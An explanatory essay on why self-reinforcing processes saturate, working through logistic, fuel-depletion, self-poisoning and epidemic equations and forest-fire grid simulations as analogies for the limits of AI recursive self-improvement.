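# Why feedback loops saturate: fuel exhaustion, self-altering environments and the forest fire as a guide to AI growth

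## Self-reinforcing processes and the question of where they stop

In a self-reinforcing process, the output increases the rate of the process. A burning tree heats its neighbours until they catch fire, and they heat theirs, so the more trees burn, the faster the fire spreads. Epidemics and rabbit populations grow the same way. Engineers and ecologists call this a positive feedback loop. It is "feedback" because part of the output comes back as input, and "positive" because that input adds to the change that produced it. "Positive" does not mean good here, and a positive feedback loop can be disastrous.

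But fires go out, and epidemics subside. Researchers in ecology, medicine and engineering have long studied why this happens and how much these processes consume first. Researchers in artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question too, because AI systems now help build their successors.

### Feedback that amplifies and feedback that corrects

A familiar example of a positive feedback loop is the squeal of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a little noise from the speaker, the amplifier strengthens it, and the speaker plays it back louder for the microphone to pick up again. If more sound comes back on each trip than went in, the volume climbs in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI that improves AI, gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the speaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second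 to cross that distance, so the volume rises once every tenth of a second.

The generation time is how long one trip around the loop takes, a term the paper borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. Growth also depends on how much each trip produces. For things one can count, such as burning trees or infected people, this is the multiplication factor, R, the average number of new events each event causes. The process grows only if R is above 1. With an R of 2, one burning tree leads to two more, then four, then eight. With an R of 0.5, a hundred burning trees lead to fifty, then twenty-five, and before long to none.

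The squeal does not get louder forever, because an amplifier cannot put out more voltage than its power supply provides. *The Magic of Feedback*, an essay on electronics and ecology, explains that the output quickly rises to that limit and stays there. This slowing and end of growth in a self-reinforcing loop is called saturation. The loop is still intact, since the microphone still picks up the speaker, and the noise will stay at full volume until somebody moves one of them. The term applies whether the process continues after growth ends, as the squeal does, or dies out, as a fire usually does.

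Negative feedback counteracts the change that set it off. A thermostat turns the furnace on when a room cools below its setting and off once the room has warmed. Most real systems contain both kinds of feedback, and their behaviour depends on which is stronger at the time. Donella Meadows illustrates this with human population in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of her textbook *Thinking in Systems*. In 2007 the world had 6.6 billion people, with about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per thousand. At those rates the population would double in a little under sixty years. If disease raised deaths to 30 per thousand, the population would shrink. If fertility instead fell steadily until births matched deaths in 2035, and both rates then stayed constant, the population would level off.

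People go on having children in all three cases, so the reinforcing loop of births never breaks. Only its strength relative to the opposing loop of deaths changes. Meadows calls this shifting dominance. Growth usually ends this way, when an opposing effect that was too small to notice at first catches up with the loop driving the growth.

### Linear, exponential and faster

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. All three columns in the table start at 100. The linear column gains 10 a month, the exponential column gains 10 per cent a month, and the last column gains 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and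 so on.

| Month | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | 30,974 |

After one month, the three columns are indistinguishable. After three months, the linear and exponential columns still differ by less than the error in many measurements. After a year, the last column is nearly a hundred times the middle one.

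Some faster-than-exponential curves go further and, on paper, reach infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who achieve this are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite. Probably nobody who works with such models expects this to happen, and the infinity is best read as a sign that the model must fail before the four years are up. The last column of the table shows a milder case, which accelerates without end but has a finite value at every date.

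The two differ in their generation time, which is how long the loop takes to go round once. A loop that improves by finite steps can reach infinity by a given date only if it goes round infinitely many times before then. For that to happen, the trips must keep getting shorter, fast enough and with no minimum length. If some step always takes at least a week, the loop can go round at most 52 times in a year, however much each trip contributes.

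The shape of a curve also depends on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially means little without a stated measure.

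### Four ways for growth to end

A feedback loop can run out of fuel, meaning whatever it needs and uses up. A supernova, for example, is a runaway explosion that stops because the star has only so much to burn.

A self-reinforcing process can stop by spoiling its own surroundings. Once a colony of microbes is large enough, its waste may poison it, even if there is still plenty of food.

Outside conditions can change. Heavy rain can put out a fire while most of the forest is still standing.

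A slower part of the loop can also limit how fast the whole loop runs. Better AI may redesign the software around a model in seconds, but the next generation of chip-making machinery could still take decades to develop.

These differences have practical consequences. A loop that has run out of fuel will start again if someone supplies more, as embers flare up when wood is added. Microbes sitting in their own poison need a cleaner vessel, and more food won't help them. When the cause is external, the growth curve can't be used to predict the stop, just as a fire's past spread doesn't indicate when it will rain. A slow part ends only the acceleration. If the generation time can fall no further but every trip around the loop still improves the system by, say, a tenth, growth becomes a steady exponential and continues until something else halts it.

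Real cases combine all of these. A forest fire uses up wood, leaves burnt ground that later flames cannot cross, and depends throughout on wind and rain. Applying the word "fuel" to a process like research stretches its meaning a good deal, because the thing used up would be the stock of undiscovered improvements. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether that stretch is legitimate.

### Whether, how high, how fast

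Arguments about runaway loops tend to treat three questions as one: whether the loop stops, how high it gets first, and how fast it gets there. All forest fires go out, but one may burn a hectare and another half a province. Fires that burn the same area may also differ in speed, with one taking three weeks and another an afternoon, which is too little time to organise an evacuation. Knowing that a fire will eventually go out is therefore not much help to people who live in the forest, who also need to know how far and how fast it will spread.

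Hardly anyone disputes that growth eventually stops in any process that needs matter and energy, but it is harder to predict how high it will get. Growth under a fixed ceiling typically follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends and flattens. Far below the ceiling, the effect that slows growth is so weak that curves with low and very high ceilings can look the same. AI also has several possible ceilings, which could be many orders of magnitude apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists limits on what even a perfect reasoner could work out, on silicon chips, on neural networks as a technique and on the available training data. It adds that progress might stall before reaching any of these because of flaws in the system that began the process.

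The highest level that growth reaches does not always last. In an essay on how to change the behaviour of systems, Meadows describes a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the taps. She would turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again, and get scalded. Delay affects growth in the same way. If the effects of a limit arrive late, the loop overshoots the level its surroundings can support and then falls. If there is also a threshold beyond which the damage is permanent, the fall can be a collapse. Growth follows a smooth S-curve only if the opposing feedback acts promptly.

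Speed matters even without an explosion. Suppose AI made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else about its course. Progress would follow the same curve to the same ceiling, but the world would get ten years of progress every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the most extreme kinds of growth are harder to achieve than earlier models implied, but it still counts this tenfold speed-up as possibly dangerous.

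### Machines that design machines

The argument about AI began with the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

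People now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, however strong or weak the effect. The term covers any division of labor, from a laboratory where people do nearly all the work and a model writes some of the code to one where no people are left. The model may alter itself or build a separate successor. The term also covers gains that stop after a few rounds, so one can accept that recursive self-improvement is happening without accepting Good's conclusion.

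Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* and the discussion beneath it that a feedback loop starts under particular conditions and may change them as it grows. A forest fire burns out because it consumes its fuel, and he suggests that AI might likewise alter the conditions that let it grow. He does not call an explosion impossible, but he objects to people who treat it as a mathematical certainty.

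Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, but none can settle it alone. Equations show what follows from their assumptions. Meadows suggests asking three questions of any such model: whether the factors that drive it are likely to behave as assumed, whether the system would respond as the model does if they did, and what drives those factors. She admits that answering the first means guessing about the future. Simulated forests, real forests and laboratory cultures reveal actual mechanisms of saturation, in some cases under close control, but none of these systems does research. Historical records include loops that did involve research and invention, each under its own conditions. Experiments in which AI models learn from the output of other AI models are closer to the subject, though they are small and the researchers choose the training data. Direct measurements of AI progress are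 the closest, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a limit to what they can show. Whether growth is heading for infinity depends on how the loop behaves all the way up, so returns measured over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor exclude it unless one assumes the shape of the curve beforehand. Measured acceleration is still some evidence, and it would be stronger alongside good data on generation times, which is one reason the paper suggests that leading AI companies might have to report theirs.

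## Equations for growth that uses up or spoils its own conditions

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, usually in terms of how large the quantity already is. The equation for exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA

Here A is the size of whatever is growing, t is time, dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, and k is the growth rate. With a k of 0.1 per day, a population of 1,000 gains about 100 in a day, and one of 10,000 gains about 1,000. Both double in roughly seven days, because the doubling time is 0.69 divided by k.

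Nothing in this equation can end the growth. Adding one term is enough to end it, and the choice of term determines how. A fixed ceiling gives a plateau. With a stock of fuel that nothing replaces, the fire goes out, usually before it has burnt everything. Waste that nothing removes leads to a collapse.

### A fixed ceiling

The logistic equation multiplies exponential growth by a factor that shrinks as A gets larger:

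dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate per head is 90 per cent of k when A is a tenth of K, 50 per cent when A is half of K, and zero when A equals K. If A starts above K, the bracket is negative and A falls, so the population settles at K from either side.

The total gain per day is the population multiplied by the rate per head. As the population rises, the rate falls, and their product is largest when A is half of K. The curve steepens until this midpoint and then flattens. The logistic curve is symmetrical about the midpoint. It takes about 6.6 doubling times to climb from 1 per cent of the ceiling to the midpoint, and as long again to reach 99 per cent.

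The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, hardly anyone used it until two Americans, the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, rediscovered it in 1920.

A population can stay at its carrying capacity, K, only if the resource that limits it remains when growth ends. Nesting sites on a cliff remain because birds occupy them without destroying them, and grass remains if it grows back as fast as rabbits eat it. The logistic equation assumes that the resource remains, and also that crowding slows growth immediately. Neither assumption suits a forest fire, which destroys its fuel.

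### A stock of fuel

For a fire, let F be the share of the forest that has not yet caught fire and B the share that is burning now. Two equations describe how they change:

dF/dt = −bFB

dB/dt = bFB − cB

The constant b measures how readily burning trees ignite others, and c is the rate at which burning trees go out. Each ignition requires one burning tree and one unburnt tree, so the number of ignitions per hour is proportional to both F and B. Trees move from F to B when they ignite and leave B when they burn out, and no new trees are added to F.

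A tree burns for 1/c hours on average, and in an untouched forest it ignites b others per hour, so the multiplication factor R at the start of the fire is b/c. As the fire spreads, some of the heat and sparks reach ground that has already burnt, and each burning tree ignites an average of only R times F others, where F is the fraction of fuel left. The fire grows as long as RF is above 1, or F is above 1/R. With an R of 2, burning peaks when half the fuel is left.

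At the fire's peak, more trees are burning than at any other time, and each still ignites one other on average. After that the average drops below one and the fire shrinks, but it continues to consume fuel.

To find out how much burns in total, divide the second equation by the first. Time drops out, leaving

dB/dF = −1 + 1/(RF)

Integrating this shows that the quantity F + B − (ln F)/R keeps the same value throughout the fire, where ln is the natural logarithm. At the start, F is practically 1 and B practically 0, so the value is 1. At the end, B is 0 again. If z is the share of the forest that has burnt by then, F is 1 − z, and the equation rearranges to

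z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

where exp(−Rz) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −Rz.

This result also follows without calculus. Over the whole fire, each tree is exposed to Rz potential ignitions on average. If these fall at random, the chance that a given tree escapes all of them is exp(−Rz), which equals the share of trees left standing, 1 − z. This gives z = 1 − exp(−Rz). Because z appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by guessing a value, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. For an R of 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 0.798, and further rounds converge to 0.797.

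| R at the start | Fuel left at the peak | Fuel left at the end | Burnt after the peak | Most burning at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 69% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7% | 19% | 48% |

A loop can therefore stop well before its fuel is gone. At an R of 1.2, more than two thirds of the forest survives, although all of it could have burnt. Even at an R of 5 a little remains, because the surviving fraction, exp(−Rz), is never zero. A new spark cannot restart the fire in what is left, because too few trees remain to sustain it. After a fire with an R of 2, for example, one burning tree ignites only about 0.4 others.

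The formula does not include the fire's speed. If trees ignited each other ten times faster and also burnt out ten times faster, R would stay the same, and the same share of the forest would burn in a tenth of the time.

These are the equations of a classic epidemic model, with uninfected people as the fuel and sick people as the fire. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end with many people still uninfected and the germ as infectious as ever. People commonly explained the end of an epidemic by supposing that nobody was left to infect or that the germ had grown weaker. Kermack and McKendrick also treated a more general case, in which a patient's infectiousness and chance of recovery vary from day to day during the illness, and the formula for the epidemic's final size keeps the same form.

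They also worked out that if the number of people who can catch the disease is slightly above the threshold for an epidemic, the epidemic infects about twice the excess, leaving the uninfected population roughly as far below the threshold as it was above it. In the row for an R of 1.2, which nearly fits this rule, the fuel starts 17 percentage points above the threshold and ends 15 below. Small changes therefore matter a great deal near an R of 1. In a population exactly at the threshold, a 5 per cent rise in infectiousness is enough to cause an epidemic that reaches about 9 per cent of people.

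Epidemiologists call the share of the population infected after an epidemic's peak the overshoot. By the peak, enough people are immune for the epidemic to shrink, so these later infections go beyond what was needed to turn it around. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proves that the overshoot in this model cannot exceed 29.84 per cent of the population. It reaches that maximum at an R of about 2.15, when five people in six catch the disease. The overshoot is smaller at a lower R because fewer people are infected altogether, and at a higher R because a larger share of infections comes before the peak.

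Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, which spread with few restrictions. They estimated an initial R of about 2.3, for which the model predicts that 57 per cent of the city is infected by the peak and 86 per cent by the end, an overshoot of 29 per cent. Antibody data suggested that 36 per cent had caught the virus by the peak and 66 per cent by mid-August, an overshoot of 30 per cent. The two overshoots are close, but the match is weaker than it looks because the model overestimates both infection totals by about 20 percentage points.

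One likely reason for such mismatches is that the equations assume everyone mixes with everyone. In the fire version, a burning tree can ignite any other tree, however far away. Grid simulations drop this assumption and let a burning tree ignite only its neighbours.

### Waste that builds up

For microbes in a sealed vessel, let N be their number and W the amount of waste around them:

dN/dt = rN(1 − W/Wc)

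dW/dt = aN

In a clean vessel, the microbes multiply at the rate r, which corresponds to k in the logistic equation. Each microbe releases an amount a of waste per hour. Wc is the critical level of waste, at which deaths equal births.

The equation for N has the same form as the logistic equation, except that the bracket contains the accumulated waste instead of the current population. When W reaches Wc, the population stops growing. It is then at its largest and producing waste at its fastest rate, so W passes Wc, the bracket turns negative, and the population falls. W keeps rising during the fall because the survivors still add waste and nothing removes it, so no population above zero can hold steady.

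Dividing one equation by the other again removes time:

dN/dW = (r/a)(1 − W/Wc)

If the vessel starts clean, with a negligible number of microbes, the solution is

N = (r/a)(W − W²/(2Wc))

The graph of population against waste is an arch. The population peaks at rWc/(2a) when W equals Wc and approaches zero as W approaches 2Wc, so the microbes release half their waste after the peak. By the end, the bracket is close to −1, and the population halves as quickly as it doubled at the start.

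Doubling the growth rate r doubles the peak population, because more microbes are alive before the waste builds up enough to stop their growth. The population also crashes sooner, but the final amount of waste is the same. In the logistic equation, a higher growth rate only brings the population to the same ceiling earlier.

The waste follows a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 2Wc. Someone who measured only the vessel's cumulative output would see it level off smoothly while the microbes that produced it died. A cumulative total can never fall, so a flat one can result from either a steady stop or a collapse.

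The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra studied a fuller version, in which a population suffers from both crowding and its own accumulated toxin. In letters that fit the ones used here, it is

dN/dt = rN − hN² − gNT

where h is the strength of crowding, g is the strength of the toxin, and T is the sum of the population over all past time. Without the toxin, this is logistic growth with a ceiling of r/h. With any toxin at all, the only steady state is zero. Parand, Rezaei and Taghavi (2010), in *Numerical approximations for population growth model by Rational Chebyshev and Hermite Functions*, give an exact formula for the peak, which depends on the starting population and on the ratio g/(rh). For a population that starts at a tenth of the crowding ceiling, the peak is 92 per cent of that ceiling when the ratio is 0.02, 77 per cent when it is 0.1, and 49 per cent when it is 0.5.

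When the toxin is weak, the population climbs quickly along a logistic curve and then declines slowly and exponentially. For a while after the peak, an observer could easily think the population had settled at its ceiling. When the toxin is strong, crowding has little effect, and the population rises and falls in the same symmetrical hump as in the simpler waste model.

Using up supplies can produce the same shape. *A Mathematical Model with a Modified Logistic Approach for Singly Peaked Population* modifies the logistic equation so that the ceiling depends on the remaining resources. In this model, a population in a closed space grows, peaks and dies out, a pattern the paper compares with records of deer herds. Bacteria that acidify their own medium are a closer example of what the waste equations describe, and laboratories have grown them under controlled conditions.

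### Delay and regrowth

Suppose that something clears the waste, removing a fixed fraction m of it per hour. The second equation becomes

dW/dt = aN − mW

and the population can now hold steady at mWc/a. If clearing is very fast, the waste in the vessel always reflects the current number of microbes, and the model reduces to the logistic equation with that level as its ceiling. If m is less than four times r, the population overshoots the ceiling, falls below it, and swings back and forth in ever smaller steps before settling. With no clearing at all, it never recovers. The plateau and the collapse are thus two ends of one range, and the position in between depends on how quickly the harm goes away compared with how quickly the population grows.

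A plain delay has a similar effect. If the braking term in the logistic equation depends on the population at an earlier time, a population that passes K keeps growing until the delay has elapsed. The population still settles smoothly if the delay is less than about half a doubling time. Longer delays cause swings that die away, but if the delay is more than about 2.3 doubling times, the swings never stop. A faster-growing process therefore needs faster correction to settle smoothly.

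Fuel can also grow back. If unburnt fuel regrows at a rate g, the fuel equation becomes

dF/dt = gF − bFB

while the equation for the fire stays the same. This is the predator-prey model, which Volterra devised for food fish and the selachians (sharks and their relatives) that eat them, as the textbook chapter *Predator-prey problems* explains. When predators are few, the fish multiply. The predators then have plenty to eat and increase until they have depleted the fish, after which they starve and the fish recover. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications to population biology* (2024) contains a short proof that this cycle returns exactly to its starting point and repeats forever.

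Even a weak ceiling on the number of fish stops the cycles repeating exactly and makes them shrink towards a steady balance. Diseases that never leave a population usually settle in the same way. In *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932), Kermack and McKendrick found that the steady states they studied were stable in all but one case, in which a disturbance set off regular oscillations.

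Regrowth also means that the timing of the next fire or epidemic matters. In a well-mixed population, R rises in proportion to the number of people who can catch the disease. If that number keeps growing while the infection is absent, the next outbreak is larger. An outbreak that begins at 1.2 times the threshold infects 31 per cent of the people at risk, while one that begins at twice the threshold infects 80 per cent of a larger group. Kermack and McKendrick warned in 1927 that an epidemic postponed for long enough could nearly wipe out a population.

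### Why early growth leaves the ceiling open

When a logistic process has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate is 1 per cent below that of a pure exponential, so something that would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a month grows by 9.9 per cent. Its level is also only about 1 per cent lower than it would have been with no ceiling. Few measurements of a growing population, epidemic or technology are accurate enough to detect differences this small.

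The table shows three processes that start at 1 and initially double every month.

| Month | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 891 | 4,503 | 8,192 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 | 65,536 |

After five months, the levels of the two processes differ by only about 3 per cent, although their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. The process with the lower ceiling reaches its midpoint just before month 10, and the other reaches its midpoint a little after month 13. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by about 3.3 doubling times, as long as the ceiling is far above the starting level. This is because the process has to grow ten times larger to reach the new midpoint, and 3.3 doublings multiply a quantity by about ten. A ceiling a thousand times higher delays the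 midpoint by only ten doubling times.

So two people whose estimates of the ceiling differ tenfold should disagree rather little about when growth will slow. If the doubling time is six months, their dates are 20 months apart, though their estimates of the size reached by then still differ tenfold.

For growth that is faster than exponential, even the difference in dates can vanish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a curve heading for infinity at a finite date may, like an exponential, be only the beginning of an S-curve, with a limiting effect that starts out very small. The simplest such case is

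dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

If the ceiling rises from 100 to 1,000 times the starting level, the midpoint comes about 2 per cent sooner, because the higher ceiling slows early growth less. A model of runaway growth can therefore be valid for a short time and still describe most of the growth.

The logistic equation makes the ceiling, K, relatively easy to find early. Its growth starts slowing immediately, if only slightly, so three exact measurements would be enough to calculate K. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that real processes need not slow down this way. They construct a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point contain no information about K.

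In one simulation, a contagion spreads through a small group and a much larger group that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two versions with quite different immunity levels and incubation periods produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply. New technologies may behave similarly, since the first people to adopt one may have little in common with the majority who decide how far it spreads.

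Sandberg and colleagues also tried to estimate the ceiling of a true logistic curve, which they had set at 1, from five noisy points taken before the midpoint. They repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They take this as evidence that knowing more about the process helps. That is surely right in general, but the test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because they assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is already 1.

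Curves fitted before the midpoint tend to place the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. For example, Pearl and Reed fitted a curve to US censuses from 1790 to 1910, and it matched closely. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* recalls that they did the computations in 1919, before the 1920 results were available. Their ceiling was about 200 million, a little over twice the 92 million people counted in 1910. The US population passed it in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*, which adds that the world population had passed Pearl's later limit of 2 billion by 1930. Verhulst's revised ceiling for Belgium, which Nautilus gives as 9.4 million, was also too low, as the country now has more than 11 million people.

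A ceiling on growth can also move. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes Pearl and Reed's suggestion that a population might pass through a series of ceilings, each replaced well before the population gets near it. The population would then never level off, even though it always had a limit.

A visible slowdown also doesn't prove that growth is about to end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model with a lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. Growth was already slowing, but the fit gave only a 26 per cent chance that the existing measures would bring the epidemic to a peak, and a 74 per cent chance that cases would keep growing exponentially at a lower rate. Spain tightened the lockdown the next day, and cases peaked around 18 April. The model cannot show how much the tightening contributed.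 When Castro and colleagues repeated the analysis with artificial data free of errors and gaps, the range of possible futures was still very wide.

It is also hard to tell from early data whether growth will end in collapse or level off. In the waste model, a population at 1 per cent of its eventual peak is growing only half a per cent more slowly than at the start. There is less warning of a collapse than of a levelling off, because the population that will collapse slows less on the way up. At half its peak, it is still growing at 71 per cent of its original rate, compared with 50 per cent for a logistic population halfway to its ceiling.

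Estimating the ceiling from something other than the growth curve avoids this problem, as the fuel model shows. A fire that initially grows about 2.7-fold in the average time a tree takes to burn has an R of 2, and the formula then gives a final burnt share of 80 per cent. Besides early growth data, this forecast requires knowing how many trees there are and assuming that any tree can ignite any other. For research, nobody knows how many improvements remain undiscovered, and equations of AI research have to assume how quickly new ones become harder to find.

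### A close fit to the wrong mechanism

These equations prove conditional claims. If a population poisons itself and nothing clears the poison, it must collapse, whatever the values of r, a and Wc. If a fire spreads by random contact through a stock of fuel that does not regrow, some fuel must survive. Such results can refute a claim that growth has to end in a particular way, as Kermack and McKendrick refuted the claim that epidemics end only when everyone has caught the disease. But neither the equations nor a good fit to the data can establish that a given population, fire or epidemic meets the conditions.

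Kermack and McKendrick tested their model on weekly deaths from plague in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. The deaths rose to a peak and then fell almost symmetrically, and the model's curve follows them closely. They cautioned that the data did not strictly meet any of their five assumptions, including that all rats were equally susceptible and equally exposed, and they advised against drawing conclusions from the fitted constants.

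Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, calls this the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology, but shows that the fit requires quite unrealistic values for the constants. Reports from the time show that plague returned to Bombay in a regular seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. The 1906 epidemic ended because the season changed, not because the city had run short of people to infect.

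No one could have detected the mistake from the shape of the curve, because the formula that Kermack and McKendrick fitted to the deaths also describes the population in the waste model. A shortage of fuel, self-poisoning and a change in the weather could each explain the same hump, but they imply different things about the following year. If the epidemic had used up its fuel, Bombay could have expected some respite until enough new people were at risk, but plague came back with the next season.

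## Forest fires: grid simulations and field studies of what stops them

Forest fires leave better evidence of why they stopped than the plague in Bombay did. Satellites record where and on roughly what day each fire stopped, so researchers can check what lay beyond its edge and whether the weather had changed.

In the simplest simulations, a fire ends when it reaches a gap in the trees, but in the field fires often end because the air turns damp or the wind drops, even though plenty of forest is left to burn.

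### How a fire front moves

A forest fire burns along a front, the line where flames meet unburned fuel. Heat from the flames warms and dries the needles, grass and twigs ahead. In *Role of buoyant flame dynamics in wildfire spread*, Finney, Cohen and colleagues (2015) found that this fine fuel ignites when flames and hot gases touch it. Radiant heat alone is not usually enough. The hot gas rises so strongly that the flames become unstable and reach the fuel ahead in bursts. *Investigating the turbulent dynamics of small-scale surface fires* describes how pairs of vortices spinning in opposite directions push the hot gas forward, and how a fire can create its own wind in still air.

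The rising plume also lifts burning bark and twigs, which start "spot fires" where they land. How far these embers travel depends on the plume and the local wind, and the fire alters both, as *Investigating Fire–Atmosphere Interaction in a Forest Canopy Using Wavelets* explains. Embers easily cross roads and other breaks in the fuel. Spot fires that start a short distance ahead generally merge with the main front. When enough embers fall, these spot fires can become the main way a fire advances, according to *Experiments on the influence of spot fire and topography interaction*.

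A fire helps create the conditions for its own spread by drying its fuel, drawing in air and starting new fires ahead of itself. All of this raises R, the number of trees that each burning tree ignites. Wind raises R further, but only on the downwind side. *What Are the Limits to the Growth of Boreal Fires?* (Janssen and Veraverbeke, 2025) explains that wind supplies oxygen, carries embers and pushes heat onto the fuel downwind, while the fire spreads upwind very slowly or not at all. Slopes have a similar effect. Flames preheat the fuel above them, so fires usually spread faster uphill than downhill.

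A patch of ground burns for a limited time and cannot burn again until something has regrown there, so a fire keeps burning only if it spreads to new fuel. It goes out if anything holds up its front for longer than the fuel there lasts.

### Trees placed at random

Even the early growth of a fire on a grid differs from the growth in the fuel equations, because a burning tree can ignite only its neighbours. Suppose a large square grid has a tree in every cell and the middle tree is set alight. At each step, every burning tree ignites its neighbours to the north, east, south and west and then burns out. Four trees burn at the first step, 8 at the second, 12 at the third and 40 at the tenth.

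The fire front is an expanding diamond. R, the average number of new trees each burning tree ignites, is 4 for the first tree, 2 at the next step and 1.1 by the tenth. It keeps falling towards 1, even though unburnt forest surrounds the fire, because most of a burning tree's neighbours have already burnt or are about to catch from another tree. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the burnt area, so growth is fast but much slower than exponential. Real fires can exceed this pace when embers start new fronts or the wind strengthens.

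NetLogo's *Fire*, a widely used teaching simulation, leaves some cells empty. It places trees at random, lights the left edge and lets the fire spread in the same four directions. There is no wind, and the fire cannot cross an empty cell. When trees cover 55 per cent of the grid, the fire has virtually no chance of reaching the right edge. At 59 per cent the chance is about even, and at 70 per cent the fire is almost certain to get across.

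The jump comes from how the trees connect. In a sparse forest they form separate clusters, and a fire burns only the cluster where it starts. The clusters grow as cover increases, and near 59 per cent a few more trees can join many clusters into one that spans the grid. Mathematicians call this point the percolation threshold. *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice* (Mertens, 2021) lists half a century of increasingly precise estimates, from 0.590 ± 0.01 in 1964 to 0.592746 and several further decimals in 2015.

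The real threshold is nearly twice what you would expect from simply counting neighbours. A tree that caught fire from one neighbour could spread it to three other cells. At 33 per cent cover, one of those three cells contains a tree on average, so by this count R should be 1 and the fire should just sustain itself. The real threshold is higher because the branches of a fire on a grid keep running into ground that other branches have already burnt.

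The threshold also depends on how the fire moves. Mertens points out that empty cells block a path across the grid only if they form a chain from one side to the other, in which cells may touch just at their corners. If the fire could also spread diagonally, it would pass through those corners, and only empty cells joined side to side could stop it. For such a chain to span the grid, 59 per cent of the cells would have to be empty, so the threshold for trees falls from 59 to 41 per cent. The 59 per cent threshold is therefore specific to one grid and one rule, and forest managers should not expect to find it in a real forest. But in real forests too, a small change in cover can make a very large difference to the burnt area.

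*Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames* (Focardi, Bagnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on the model for secondary school students in Florence. The students had to find a tree density at which 40 to 60 per cent of the forest burns. This is hard because very little burns below the threshold density and nearly everything burns above it. Close to the threshold, results at the same density vary widely between runs, depending on where the trees stand and which one catches fire first. This perplexed the students, who had expected the same settings to give the same result.

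At or above the threshold, the burnt share follows an S-curve over time. In the fuel equations, R alone determined the height of that curve. On a grid near the threshold, the fire's final size depends largely on chance, even when the density and the rules are fully known.

### Regrowth and lightning

A forest that has burnt grows back, and its next fire depends on the pattern the last one left. The best-known simulation of this is the Drossel-Schwabl model, which two physicists introduced in 1992. It applies four rules to every cell at each step:

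- A burning tree becomes an empty cell.
- A tree catches fire if at least one of its neighbours is burning.
- A tree with no burning neighbour catches fire with a small probability f, which represents lightning.
- An empty cell grows a tree with a probability p.

Trees grow slowly, lightning is much rarer than growth, and a fire ends before any trees regrow. The behaviour therefore depends on the ratio p/f, usually written θ, which is roughly the number of attempts to grow a tree between two lightning strikes.

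The average size of a fire follows from simple bookkeeping. Over a long period, the forest must lose as many trees to fire as it gains from growth. Only attempts on empty cells succeed, so if ρ is the share of cells with trees, the average number of trees burnt per strike is

s = θ(1 − ρ)

With 40 per cent cover and a θ of 1,000, each strike burns 600 trees on average. Only 40 per cent of strikes hit a tree and the rest burn nothing, so the strikes that hit burn an average of 1,500 trees. *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model* (Pruessner and Jensen, 2002) reports 1,511 from a simulation with almost exactly these values.

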